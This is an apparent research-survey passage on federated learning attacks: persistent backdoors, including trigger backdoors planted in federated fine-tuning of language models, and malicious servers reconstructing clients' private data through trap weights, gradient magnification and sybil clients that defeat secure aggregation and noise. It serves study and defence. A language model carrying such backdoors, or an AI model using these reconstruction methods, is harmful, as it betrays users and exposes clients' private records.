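A backdoor fades because honest clients keep adjusting the weights that hold it. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) slows this by confining the attacker's changes to weights that honest updates barely alter. The paper measures a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack in which its success rate stays above 50%. On a next-word model trained on Reddit posts, Neurotoxin increased the lifespan from 11 rounds for an ordinary backdoor to 67.

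Results from different papers are hard to compare because each team uses different numbers of attackers and rounds, and different training settings. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran many of the published attacks under the same conditions. The attacker controlled 10% of the clients, and the server drew clients at random. The attack began after the model had converged and ran for 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds without it. The table gives the results under plain averaging. Success rates are averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and a lifespan of 299 means the backdoor still worked when the experiment ended. FEMNIST is a set of handwritten characters divided by writer.

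| Type of backdoor | CIFAR-10, success | CIFAR-10, lifespan | FEMNIST, success | FEMNIST, lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern of pixels | 58.2% | 263 | 65.2% | 48 |
| Pattern split among attackers | 37.8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Rare, unusual inputs | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
| Optimised pattern (A3FL) | 96.9% | 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
| Pattern from a trained generator (IBA) | 100.0% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |

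The strongest attacks adapt the trigger to the current model. Part of their success comes from the trigger alone, because optimised triggers fooled the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before the attacker had sent any poisoned updates. The lifespan measure also understates some persistence. The backdoor based on rare inputs has a lifespan of zero on CIFAR-10 because its success rate rarely exceeded 50%, even during the attack.

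Dao and colleagues also tested model replacement on text, using a next-word model for Reddit and a small language model, ALBERT, that classified tweets by mood. The success rate stayed above 95% for all 200 rounds after the attack. This is far longer than the 11 rounds in *Neurotoxin*, but the attackers were much stronger. They controlled 10% of the clients and poisoned all of their data for 200 rounds, and the server did not clip their updates. In *Neurotoxin*'s Reddit tests, the server clipped every update and the attacker sent as few as 0.2% of them.

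The honest clients' training settings can matter just as much. In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Lachnit and Karame (2025) noticed that the honest clients' learning rate in the original A3FL experiments dropped sharply just as the attack began, so those clients did less to overwrite the backdoor. A constant learning rate shortened the backdoor's lifespan by up to 79%, but also reduced ordinary accuracy by up to 9.7%. With more careful tuning, the lifespan fell by as much as 98.6% and accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points. Much of the apparent durability of some published attacks therefore comes from how researchers configured the honest clients.

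Dao and colleagues found that a high server learning rate lets the attacker plant a backdoor faster but also lets honest clients remove it faster, while a low rate slows both.

Attackers have continued to make backdoors last longer. *SPA* (2025) describes a backdoor that imitates the features of the class it targets, so it conflicts less with honest training. With no defence in place, it kept a success rate above 90% for more than 900 rounds after a 100-round attack by three malicious clients. A3FL lasted about as long in the same test, and the other attacks faded quickly. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), which studied surveillance systems, attackers who participated intermittently reached an average peak success rate of 56.7% under plain averaging, compared with 77.1% for those who attacked continuously. But the intermittent attackers reduced ordinary accuracy by only 1.7%, compared with 7.5%, so a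 server would be less likely to notice them.

### Backdoors in language models

Federated learning is now also used to fine-tune language models, often with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. Experiments with such fine-tuning typically involve about ten clients, so a dishonest client has far more influence than a single phone among thousands.

In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models of about seven billion weights each for 20 rounds. Up to four of the ten clients were dishonest. These clients trained on poisoned examples and multiplied their updates by only 1.2, since that many attackers have little need for scaling. Under plain averaging, LLaMA2 refused 40% to 91% of requests containing a trigger, depending on which of five kinds was used, and about 1% or less of requests without one. Mistral refused 21% to 41% of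 requests containing a trigger.

In the same paper's jailbreak tests, LLaMA2 complied with harmful requests 43% to 57% of the time when the trigger was present and 40% to 47% when it was absent. The poisoned training seems to have weakened the model's safeguards in general, and the trigger added little, so we can learn little about backdoors from these results.

A backdoor can also enter the shared model without any dishonest client. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) considers an attacker who plants poisoned examples in public data that honest clients use. When 10% of every client's data was poisoned, the attack succeeded 93% to 99.5% of the time in question-answering tasks, even with a trigger as ordinary as the word "Firstly". With 2% poisoned, it still succeeded more than 70% of the time. In *ProtegoFed*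 (2026), backdoor behaviour also began at about 2% but became pronounced only near 10%.

Poisoned examples do the most damage when many clients hold them. When Zhao and colleagues gave poisoned data to only one client in ten, again at 10% of its examples, the attack's success rate was below 1%, which agrees with Bhagoji's finding that averaging dilutes one client's poisoned data. The success rate rose above 60% when four clients in ten held poisoned data. About 4% of all the data was poisoned in that case, yet the attack did no better than with 2% spread evenly across all clients. Averaging preserves the direction that the affected clients' updates share, while their other differences cancel out.

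The number of dishonest clients can be a poor predictor of an attack's success. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), which studied image models, three malicious clients with 34% of the averaging weight reached a backdoor success rate of only 22% after 50 rounds. In a separate attack that swapped the labels of circles, malicious clients with half of the weight had no effect, because they held only 21% of the circle images. Three malicious clients that held 64% of the circle images raised the success rate to 12.6%.

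These studies of large language models do not establish how long a backdoor lasts once the poisoning stops. The closest evidence comes from non-federated training. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning on clean data reduced a simple backdoor's success rate to below 5% in two small models, while a version with an optimised trigger stayed close to 100%. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean fine-tuning cut an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in a model with seven billion weights. After further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, the rate was 44%, compared with 81% for a backdoor designed to persist.

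## How can a dishonest server read clients' data by altering the model?

Unlike a dishonest client, a dishonest server chooses the weights that clients train on. Ordinary gradient inversion works poorly on large batches. The best method available in 2021 recovered only 28% of the photos in a batch of 48, according to *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021). A dishonest server can instead send weights that keep records separate in the gradient, then read some of those records directly from it.

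### Why a gradient can contain the input

In a linear (or fully connected) layer, each neuron multiplies the input x by its weights w and adds a bias b:

y = w · x + b

To train the neuron, a client calculates how the loss L changes with the weights and the bias:

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂y) · x

∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂y

The weight gradient is therefore the input multiplied by the bias gradient. The client sends both, so the server can divide one by the other to get the input:

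x = (∂L/∂w) / (∂L/∂b)

For example, suppose the input is a picture with two pixels, (0.8, 0.3), and ∂L/∂y is −0.5. The client reports a weight gradient of (−0.40, −0.15) and a bias gradient of −0.5. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (0.8, 0.3), the original picture.

A second picture, (0.2, 0.9), for which ∂L/∂y is −0.3, adds (−0.06, −0.27) to the weight gradient and −0.3 to the bias gradient, so the totals are (−0.46, −0.42) and −0.8. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient now gives (0.575, 0.525), a blend of the two pictures. With a hundred pictures, the server can learn almost nothing about any one of them from the blend.

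But many layers pass y through a ReLU, a function that outputs y if it is positive and zero otherwise. A picture for which the neuron outputs zero adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one picture in the batch produces a positive output, the division returns that picture exactly, however large the batch.

This can happen by chance. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) measured how often it happens in a layer of 1,000 neurons with random weights and batches of 100 records. A passive server could recover about 22% of the labelled photos from ImageNet, 25% of the film reviews from IMDB and 6% of the digits from MNIST. An active server can raise these rates.

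### An added layer that sorts the inputs

Fowl and colleagues insert a linear layer into the model, usually at the front. All its neurons have the same weights, which measure one simple property of the input, such as an image's average brightness. Each neuron has a different bias, which acts as a threshold, so the neuron activates only for images above a certain brightness.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and three images have brightness 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. All three images contribute to the first neuron's gradients, the two brightest to the second's, and only the brightest to the third's. Subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's leaves only the darkest image's contribution, and division then recovers that image. The other two images cancel exactly because the server sets the next layer's weights so that an image contributes equally to the gradients of every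 neuron it activates.

The server can read an image if no other image's brightness falls between the same two thresholds. To space the thresholds well, it needs a rough estimate of how brightness varies across the clients' images, which it can get from a small sample of similar images.

Fowl and colleagues put a layer with 128 thresholds in front of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and recovered most of a batch of 64 ImageNet photos almost perfectly. The recovered images had an average PSNR, a measure of accuracy, of 75.75 decibels, compared with 12.93 for an earlier attack on batches of eight. At 20 decibels, the typical pixel error is about a tenth of the full brightness range, and each extra 20 decibels makes it ten times smaller.

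Larger batches need more thresholds and so a larger layer. But a server that wants only a single image from a batch needs two neurons, which add about 1% to ResNet-18's parameters. The server sets a narrow brightness range that sometimes contains exactly one image. It can expect to recover an image from about one in four batches, whatever their size. Fowl and colleagues extracted an exact copy of a photo of a minibus from an update averaged over 16,384 images. The minibus's licence plate was legible in the copy, and they blanked it out for publication.

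Federated averaging makes the attack harder because the thresholds shift during each client's local training. A version with a different activation function still left about 70% of images identifiable when a client split 64 images over eight small steps.

The server must control the model's architecture to add a layer. Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, consider this change trivial to stop. If a client already has its own copy of the architecture, common machine-learning software either reports an error or ignores weights for a layer that the copy lacks. But this behaviour protects only clients that don't take the architecture from the server. Fowl and colleagues had in mind an organisation that designs its own model and trains it through an existing federated learning service. Some models for text and tables also have suitable linear layers already, so the server needs to change only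 the weights. It can let the layer train normally for many rounds and send the malicious weights later.

Noise can disrupt the division, but Fowl and colleagues found that images were still recognisable after they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the gradients. The standard deviation alone does not determine the privacy guarantee, which also depends on the clipping bound.

### Trap weights

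Boenisch and colleagues alter the weights of an existing layer, rather than adding a new one, so that each neuron responds to very few inputs. They call the altered weights "trap weights". In each neuron, a random half of the weights are negative and the rest are positive but slightly smaller in magnitude. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the weighted sum is usually negative and the ReLU outputs zero.

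In the two-pixel example, a neuron with weights (−1, 0.7) gives −0.59 for the first picture and 0.43 for the second, so only the second activates it. A neuron with weights (0.7, −1) gives 0.26 and −0.76, so only the first activates it. The server can now recover both pictures exactly. In a real layer the negative weights are in random positions, so different records tend to activate different neurons.

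With 1,000 neurons and batches of 100 ImageNet photos, trap weights raised the share of active neurons that responded to exactly one photo from 4.4% to 51.4%. The share of photos recovered rose less, from 21.8% to 45.7%, because several of these neurons can respond to the same photo. For IMDB reviews, recovery rose from 25% to 65% in batches of 100, but reached only 26% in batches of 200.

The server must control the weights. Ideally, it also has a few records similar to the clients' data, so it can decide how much to shrink the positive weights. It can send trap weights to a few chosen clients and train normally with everyone else. The same researchers later used trap weights against noisy, aggregated updates.

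Image classifiers are harder to attack this way because they usually begin with convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns. The linear layers come later and never receive the original image. Boenisch and colleagues get round this by setting the convolutional filters to copy the image through unchanged. A copying filter has one large entry and zeros everywhere else. Wang and Li point out that a client can find it by comparing each filter's largest entry with the sum of the others, although Boenisch and colleagues call their changes inconspicuous.

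### Magnifying one record

Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification*, alter only the last layer, which turns the model's internal features into a score for each class. Their attack therefore works on classifiers of almost any design. The server picks a target class c and sets the weights for all other classes to zero. The only training signal that then reaches the earlier layers is

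(p − t) · W_c

where W_c is the set of weights for class c, p is the probability that the model gives to that class, and t is 1 for records in the class and 0 for the rest. The server also gives the other classes a large bias, which pushes p close to zero. The signal nearly vanishes for records outside the class and stays near −W_c for records inside it, so the target class dominates the update. Wei and colleagues' dishonest client had to poison the shared model to get a similar effect, whereas the server can simply write the weights it wants.

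If a batch contains several records from the target class, the server picks one internal feature and sets a threshold on it, hoping that exactly one record falls on the magnified side. If there are M such records and each has a 1/M chance of doing so, the probability that exactly one does is

M · (1/M) · (1 − 1/M)^(M−1) = (1 − 1/M)^(M−1)

The attack's chance of success is 50% for two records and 39% for ten, and it never falls below 1/e, or about 37%. When the attack succeeds, the update is almost the gradient of a single record, so ordinary gradient inversion works much better.

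The server has to know how the feature varies to place the threshold. It can find out by dividing the last layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient, which gives the average feature of the target class. It can measure some users and attack others if the clients are phones, or query the same client over many rounds if they are a few hospitals. The attack recovers only one record at a time, and a last layer full of zeros is easy to notice.

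### ARES and the unchanged architecture

More recent attacks are designed to extract whole batches without changing the architecture. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear layer that the model already has, even one deep inside. The server gives this layer identical weights and graded thresholds, as in *Robbing the Fed*. Division then yields each image's features as they entered the layer, and the server must reconstruct the image from these.

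Many different images could produce roughly the same features. To choose among them, ARES relies on the fact that natural images are compressible: a few wave patterns of different frequencies can describe most of a photo. If α lists the strength of each pattern, h is the recovered set of features, and A and k describe what the model's earlier layers do to the patterns, the server looks for the α that minimises

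‖α‖₁ + ‖h − Aα − k‖

The first term favours images made of few patterns, and the second favours images that match the features. To make the problem solvable, the server gives the first convolutional layer random weights and sets the later ones to copy their input.

On ImageNet, ARES averaged a PSNR of 105 decibels for batches of 32, 91 for batches of 64 and 42 for batches of 256. The sorting attack from *Robbing the Fed* scored between 15 and 17 in the same tests, and trap weights about 13. The test conditions explain part of this gap. Gong and colleagues did not allow an added layer, and they centred the pixel values on zero, as is common practice, so a ReLU sets to zero roughly half of the values that the older attacks try to copy through. The test models were also small, and the image classifier had only two convolutional and two linear layers.

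ARES is one of the few recent attacks of this kind that its developers tested under noise. They added Laplace noise to the gradients from batches of 32 ImageNet photos. At ε = 10, the reconstructions scored about 20 decibels, a large drop that may still leave a photo recognisable. An ε of 10 is a very loose guarantee, as it allows one record to make an outcome about 22,000 times as likely. Gong and colleagues report that more noise sharply reduced the model's accuracy.

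### Recovering one record and subtracting it

The sorting attack and trap weights recover only records that are already isolated. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, September 2026) shows that each recovered record can help isolate others.

Suppose the server has recovered the picture (0.8, 0.3) from one neuron, and another neuron responds to both pictures, with a weight gradient of (−0.46, −0.42) and a bias gradient of −0.8. The server runs the known picture through its own copy of the model and finds that it contributed (−0.40, −0.15) and −0.5 to these gradients. Subtracting these contributions leaves (−0.06, −0.27) and −0.3, and dividing the first by the second gives the other picture, (0.2, 0.9). In a larger batch, the server repeats this until it can't isolate a new record from any neuron.

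The server needs a record's label to calculate that record's contribution, so it tries every class and keeps the one that reproduces the observed bias gradient. If no class fits, the supposed record is a blend of several, and the server discards it because subtracting a false record would corrupt every later step.

An active server can extend the chain by choosing the biases so that some neurons respond to one record, some to two and others to more. The proportions come from error-correcting codes, which use a similar process to rebuild messages with missing pieces. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images recovered with a layer of 1,000 neurons. All three attacks use repeated subtraction.

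| Server's weights | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random weights (passive) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% | 2.7% |
| A modified form of trap weights | 96.2% | 81.6% | 40.5% | 3.7% |
| Chosen biases, set using one batch of similar data | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 46.9% |

A server without similar data can estimate suitable biases, and an attack using such estimates recovered 98% of ImageNet photos in batches of 300. The passive attack recovered 94.7% of ImageNet photos in batches of 128, more than trap weights achieved in 2021 with batches of 100. On MNIST, it recovered only 48% of the digits in batches of 64 and under 2% in batches of 128. All these attacks tend to recover unusual records first, because those records activate neurons that few others do.

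The attack requires a linear first layer and clients that return a single gradient. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave federated averaging and convolutional first layers to future work, and they report no tests with added noise. Noise would probably be a serious obstacle, because the attack depends on exact matches and any error carries over into later subtractions.

### Can clients detect an altered model?

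Wang and Li argue that, under realistic conditions, a malicious server's attack cannot be both highly effective and hard to detect, and they conclude that such attacks are not a serious threat in practice. Their argument is strong for the early attacks, which leave obvious traces such as extra layers, copying filters or a last layer full of zeros.

Clients can also inspect their gradients before sending them. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2023) proposed dividing the length of the largest gradient in a batch by the total length of all the others, and treating a high ratio as a warning. If one record has a gradient of length 60 and 31 others have length 1, the ratio is about 1.9, above the usual alarm level of 1. Wen's attack drives the ratio to infinity. But when Wang and Li tried the check on the sorting attack, the ratio stayed near zero, because that attack exposes many records without making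 any one gradient much larger than the rest.

The same 2023 paper introduced SEER, an attack designed to pass such checks. The server trains the malicious weights together with a secret decoder, so the weights contain no hand-made pattern. SEER can extract an image from batches as large as 512. Wang and Li reply that SEER depends on batch normalisation, which rescales each image's features using the average and spread of the whole batch. This lets the server always target exactly one image per batch, such as the darkest. Many newer models normalise each image separately, which removes this advantage. Wang and Li also argue that the many local steps of federated averaging would overwrite the malicious weights. Both objections are plausible, but they rest mainly on theory.

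Wang and Li also built a detector in which the client runs five trial training steps on 128 of its own records and looks for abnormal jumps in the model's statistics. This takes less than a second. An honest model's score stayed below 4,000, while Wen's attack produced scores of nearly 100 billion. They tabulate results only for this attack, which the simpler gradient check already catches.

Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. They tested SEER and three other attacks that were claimed to be stealthy or had never been checked for detectability. Their client checks for weight patterns that ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce, and for odd behaviour in the loss and gradients. They report that clients could detect these attacks effectively without changing the training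 protocol.

The same kind of inspection would probably reveal ARES. It leaves the architecture unchanged, but its linear layer has identical rows and most of its convolutional filters copy their input. Gong and colleagues tested five defences, but none involved a client examining the model. It is less clear whether inspection would reveal the active version of the cascading attack, which can keep ordinary random weights and change only the biases. It would then lack these patterns, although a client might notice that many neurons almost never respond to its data.

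These checks protect only clients that run them. *No More Guessing* (2026), another attack that keeps the architecture unchanged, assumes that clients use the weights they receive without checking them. This is reasonable for phones, since the company that runs the server often also supplies the training program. Carletti and colleagues also assume that each client has kept its own model from an earlier round, but most phones take part only once. Hospitals are better placed because they can run their own software and compare successive models.

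Inspecting the model does not help against the passive cascading attack, because the server sends an unaltered model. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) found that a server which follows the protocol is unlikely to reconstruct images from modern vision models, even from a single-image update. But they studied search-based gradient inversion, and they caution that their results may not apply to other kinds of data. They describe a Swedish project in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The project was not extended after the privacy regulator warned that model weights might expose patients' information. It used tabular data, and models for such data often begin with a linear layer. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's passive attack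 on a table of phone-sensor readings recovered every record in batches of 64 and 47.5% of those in batches of 128.

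## How can a server get past secure aggregation and shared noise?

Most of the server's attacks described so far need one client's update on its own. Secure aggregation gives the server only a sum, which mixes the records of hundreds of clients. But a dishonest server can isolate one client's data without breaking the masks, either by sending the other clients a model that makes their updates zero or by replacing those clients with fakes. Distributed DP, in which each client adds a small share of the noise, still protects the target when the other clients' updates are zero, but does very little when those clients are fake.

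### Sending different models to different clients

Secure aggregation hides the values clients submit, but the server influences those values by choosing the weights that clients train on. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2022) describes an attack called gradient suppression that exploits this influence. The server sends the ordinary model to its target and a "dead" model to every other client.

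To make a dead model, the server sets the weights of a ReLU layer to zero and its biases to zero or below. Every neuron in the layer then outputs zero whatever the input, so the layer's gradients are zero. In a plain network of ReLU layers, doing this to the first layer zeroes every gradient except those of the last layer's biases, which the server can ignore. If the target's update is 20 and every other client's is 0, the masks cancel and the server sees a sum of 20. The attack works equally well with ten clients or a million, and it needs no fake or colluding clients.

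The clients with the dead model could easily notice the attack, because honest training almost never produces an all-zero update, but the target has no such clue. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that clients drop out when they compute an all-zero gradient, which would leave too few participants for the server to unmask the sum.

A stealthier version gets around this check by switching off only two parameters in the other clients' models, about 0.0007% of the total in ResNet-20, an image classifier. Honest gradients already contain many zeros, so two more are hard to spot. In the target client's copy, the server trains the layers leading to those two parameters so that they receive a gradient only if a particular record is in the batch. If the summed gradient is non-zero there, the server can infer that the target holds the record. On three sets of small photographs, the attack was about 99%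 accurate for batches of up to 128 images and more than 96% accurate for batches of 512. It never missed a record that was present, and its errors were false positives caused by similar images.

Pasquini and colleagues also propose a remedy that adds no extra round of communication. Each client could derive the mask it shares with another client from both their shared secret and the weights it received. If two honest clients received different models, their masks would no longer cancel, and the server would get a meaningless number. The remedy doesn't suit asynchronous training, in which clients work on different versions of the model by design, and it doesn't stop a server from sending the same malicious model to everyone.

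Distributed DP helps even without this remedy. A client with a dead model still adds its share of noise, because it adds the noise after training. The server therefore receives the target's update plus everyone's noise, which is the full amount the guarantee requires. The target loses its anonymity, however, since the server knows whose noisy update it has. Pasquini and colleagues note that clients colluding with the server can weaken this protection by leaving out their noise.

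### Filling the round with fake clients

The researchers behind trap weights took that weakness to its extreme. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, describe a server that surrounds its target with sybils:

1. The server adds fake clients to the pool of participants.
2. It selects the target for a round and gives the other M − 1 places to sybils.
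3. It sends out a model with trap weights, which make individual records easier to separate.
4. The target trains on its data, clips its gradients, adds its share of noise and masks the result.
5. The sybils send zeros and add no noise.
6. The masks cancel, leaving the server with the target's update and the target's own noise.

The server does this in only a few rounds and trains honestly in the others, so it still ends up with a useful model.

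The target's noise is small because its size assumes that the other clients will add theirs. Each of the M clients adds Gaussian noise with variance

σ²c² / (M − 1)

where c is the clipping bound and σ sets the total amount of noise. If only h clients add their shares, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of

σc · √(h / (M − 1))

Suppose M = 100, σ = 0.1 and c = 1. If all 100 clients add noise, as they do when the server sends out dead models, the total noise has a standard deviation just over 0.1. Dividing the variance by M − 1 instead of M keeps the standard deviation at 0.1 even if one client adds no noise. If the target is the only honest client, the standard deviation falls to 0.1/√99, or about 0.01, a tenth of what the target was promised. The shortfall grows with the number of clients. With 1,000 clients and only one honest, the standard deviation is about 0.003.

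Under the earlier approximation for distributed DP, ε is inversely proportional to the noise in the sum, so here it rises from about 10 to about 100. The promised protection was already weak, since the σ of 0.1 is a tenth of the noise multiplier McMahan and colleagues used for their next-word model. A σ of 1 would have made the experiments a harder test of distributed DP.

### How many fakes does the server need?

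Boenisch and colleagues tested rounds of 50 participants with 20 CIFAR-10 photos each, replacing different numbers of honest clients with sybils. The first three columns of the table give their results, and the last gives the result of the noise formula for each case. The count of honest clients includes the target.

| Honest clients out of 50 | Share of the target's photos individually recoverable | Average signal-to-noise ratio | Noise compared with the promised amount |
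|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.015 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.633 | 0.010 | 32% |
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.008 | 45% |
| 20 | 0.250 | 0.008 | 64% |
| 30 | 0.133 | 0.007 | 78% |
| 40 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 90% |

The paper's text gives 95% for the first case, but its table gives 0.867. An appendix reports roughly 95% for MNIST digits in batches of 20, so the 95% in the text may be the MNIST figure, used by mistake.

"Individually recoverable" seems to mean that the server can separate a photo from the others, whether or not the recovered copy is clear. Even with the target alone, the average signal-to-noise ratio was only 0.015, and elsewhere in the paper the researchers discard any copy with a ratio below 1. They attribute the decline down the table to mixing, since each additional honest client adds 20 more photos to the sum. The extra noise may also have contributed, but the experiment doesn't separate the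 two effects.

Although these results suggest that the server has to control most of a round, *Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that could work with fewer clients under its control. Secure aggregation lets the surviving clients reveal either a client's pairwise masks or its private mask, but never both. Suppose 100 clients take part, any 67 of them can rebuild a secret, and 34 are sybils. The server divides the 66 honest clients into two groups of 33 and tells one group that the target has dropped out and the other that it has not. Each group supplies 33 shares of a different secret, and the sybils supply 34 shares of both, so the server has the 67 it needs for each and can strip all the masks from the target's update. The other honest clients added their noise to their own updates, so the target is protected only by its own share of noise.

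A smaller number of dishonest clients can still weaken the guarantee for everyone. Jiang and colleagues analysed a system in which 700 clients trained a classifier of handwritten characters for 50 rounds, with 70 clients in each. When 40% of the participants left out their noise, ε reached 11.8 instead of the intended 6. This raised the bound on how much one client's data can change the probability of an outcome from a factor of about 400 to about 130,000.

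### Getting clearer records from noisy gradients

The server reads a record by dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient, and the target's noise affects both. The two-pixel picture (0.8, 0.3) from the previous section has a weight gradient of (−0.40, −0.15) and a bias gradient of −0.5. If the noise shifts each value by 0.01, to (−0.39, −0.16) and −0.49, division gives (0.80, 0.33), which is almost the original picture.

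Suppose the model already handles this picture well, so that its gradients are 25 times smaller: (−0.016, −0.006) and −0.02. The same noise turns the result into (0.6, 1.6), which isn't a valid picture. Throughout their tests, Boenisch and colleagues found that records with large gradients came out much more clearly, although every gradient received the same amount of noise. When they extracted film reviews, the attack occasionally failed on a review the model already classified correctly, because that review's gradient was close to zero.

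The server can reduce the noise by averaging. With trap weights, as many as 70 of a layer's 1,000 neurons can activate only for the same photo, and each gives the server a separate noisy copy of it. The noise in the copies is largely independent, so averaging k of them reduces its standard deviation by a factor of about √k, or more than eight for 70 copies. The added sorting layer from *Robbing the Fed* yields only one copy of each record, which is why Boenisch and colleagues preferred trap weights.

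The server doesn't know which copies show the same photo, so it discards the noisiest ones, then groups the rest by similarity and averages each group. This worked best with at least twice as many groups as photos in the batch. The paper shows recognisable CIFAR-10 pictures recovered this way at M = 100 and σ = 0.1, but it presents a selection of images, not a measured success rate.

Clipping limits the length of a whole layer's gradient rather than each neuron's, so a neuron can have a larger gradient when fewer others are active. With a bound of 1, each neuron in a layer of 1,000 equally active neurons can have a gradient of length at most 1/√1000, or about 0.03. If only 100 are active, the limit rises to 0.1, and if only one is active, it is 1.

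Boenisch and colleagues sketch how a server could exploit this. The server adds an extra class that none of the data belongs to, and strongly connects only a few neurons to it. The model then wrongly assigns records to that class, which produces large gradients on those few neurons. When the server used 100 of the 1,000 neurons, the signal-to-noise ratio of the recovered data exceeded 1.5. The noise in that test was only 0.001, a tenth of the lone client's noise in the earlier example. The extra class changes the model's architecture, which a client with its own copy could detect.

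### Does this server break the rules?

Boenisch and colleagues write that their server "does not deviate from the protocol" and uses only valid operations, but this holds only if we treat the server and the fake clients it controls (sybils) as separate parties. Federated learning allows the server to enrol clients, choose who takes part and set the model's weights. The sybils, however, break the protocol by sending invented updates and leaving out their noise.

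The distinction is less clear if the sybils follow the protocol. They could train on real data, add the correct amount of noise and even prove that they had done so. The server would still know exactly what they sent, including the noise, and could subtract their contributions from the sum. The only irregularity would be that one party controls all the clients but one.

*Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) uses the term "semi-malicious" for a server that follows the training protocol but manipulates the selection of clients. This report defines such a server as an active adversary because it misuses its role to learn more than it could by observing. The label matters because a guarantee against an honest-but-curious server assumes that enough participants are real and independent, and the protocol does not check this.

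### The test devices in Gboard

Boenisch and colleagues cite an experiment at Google as evidence that an operator could carry out the attack. For *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data* (2020), Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues added 189 synthetic devices to the training of a Spanish next-word model for the Gboard keyboard. These devices held random five-word phrases among ordinary sentences. To measure privacy, the researchers later checked whether the model had memorised the phrases. They assumed that the server was trustworthy.

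The experiment shows that an operator can put fake clients into a live system and have them take part unusually often. Each fake client was expected to participate in about 1,150 of the 2,000 rounds, at least ten times as often as any real phone. The fake clients were always available and ignored the scheduling rule that makes a real phone wait after taking part.

But the 189 devices never came close to filling a round, which combined updates from 20,000 clients. On average, about 109 of those clients, or roughly 0.5%, would have been synthetic. Isolating one phone in such a round would take 19,999 sybils, or about a third of that number if the server used them to remove the masks. The obstacle is smaller if the operator can also choose the size of the round, because the same 189 devices could isolate one phone in a round of 190.

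*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes several controls that would hinder such attacks. Google's engineers use code review to enforce minimum round sizes, restrict access to the aggregation service and require more than one person to authorise certain actions. Phones also have to present a token that shows they are genuine. These measures should stop outsiders with a botnet and make an attack harder for a single rogue employee. They offer less protection against the company itself, which runs the service that checks the tokens. Boenisch and colleagues suggest that a few colluding employees might be able to carry out an attack, since two or three people can often approve a change to a company's code. This is plausible, but the Gboard experiment provides no evidence that such a group could get past all of these controls unnoticed.

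### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy is for each client to add enough noise to protect itself, with variance σ²c² instead of σ²c²/(M − 1). This is local DP, and it works however many of the other clients are fake. But the noise accumulates, as described earlier. With 100 honest clients, the noise in the sum has ten times the standard deviation it would have under distributed DP. Gilbert (2022), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, proposes a compromise in which clients add more noise as the number of participants grows, because averaging over more clients makes the noise less harmful. Gilbert reports that with enough clients this stopped the reconstruction attacks then known. A client would still need a trustworthy count of the participants, but that count normally comes from the server.

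A second approach takes the choice of participants away from the server. In Lotto, a system by Jiang and colleagues, each client combines its secret key with public information about the round to produce a random number, which determines whether it takes part. The client also produces a proof that lets other participants check the number without seeing the key. This stops the server from picking a target and filling the rest of the round with dishonest clients. If 1,000 of 100,000 clients are dishonest, they should make up about 1% of each round, even though there are enough of them to fill a round of several hundred. Jiang and colleagues report that Lotto made rounds less than 10% longer.

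Random selection keeps the share of sybils in a round close to their share of the population, so it helps little if the server can enrol unlimited sybils. Lotto relies on an independent registry of clients' keys to control enrolment. In the two main attack papers, Pasquini and colleagues consider a registry sufficient to rule out simple sybil attacks, while Boenisch and colleagues object that the server could register its sybils like any other client. Whether a registry keeps sybils out depends on who runs it and what it checks. A consortium of ten hospitals can easily confirm that its members exist. For phones, the registry would have to distinguish real owners from invented ones, and the company best placed to do that may also run the server.

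A third possibility is to add the noise inside the cryptographic protocol, so that the server sees only a sum with the full amount of noise. The protocol would have to hide the noise from the sybils too, or the server could learn it from them and subtract it. In 2023, Boenisch and colleagues knew of no protocol that did this for model updates, and they expected that one would be impractical to run because updates contain so many values.

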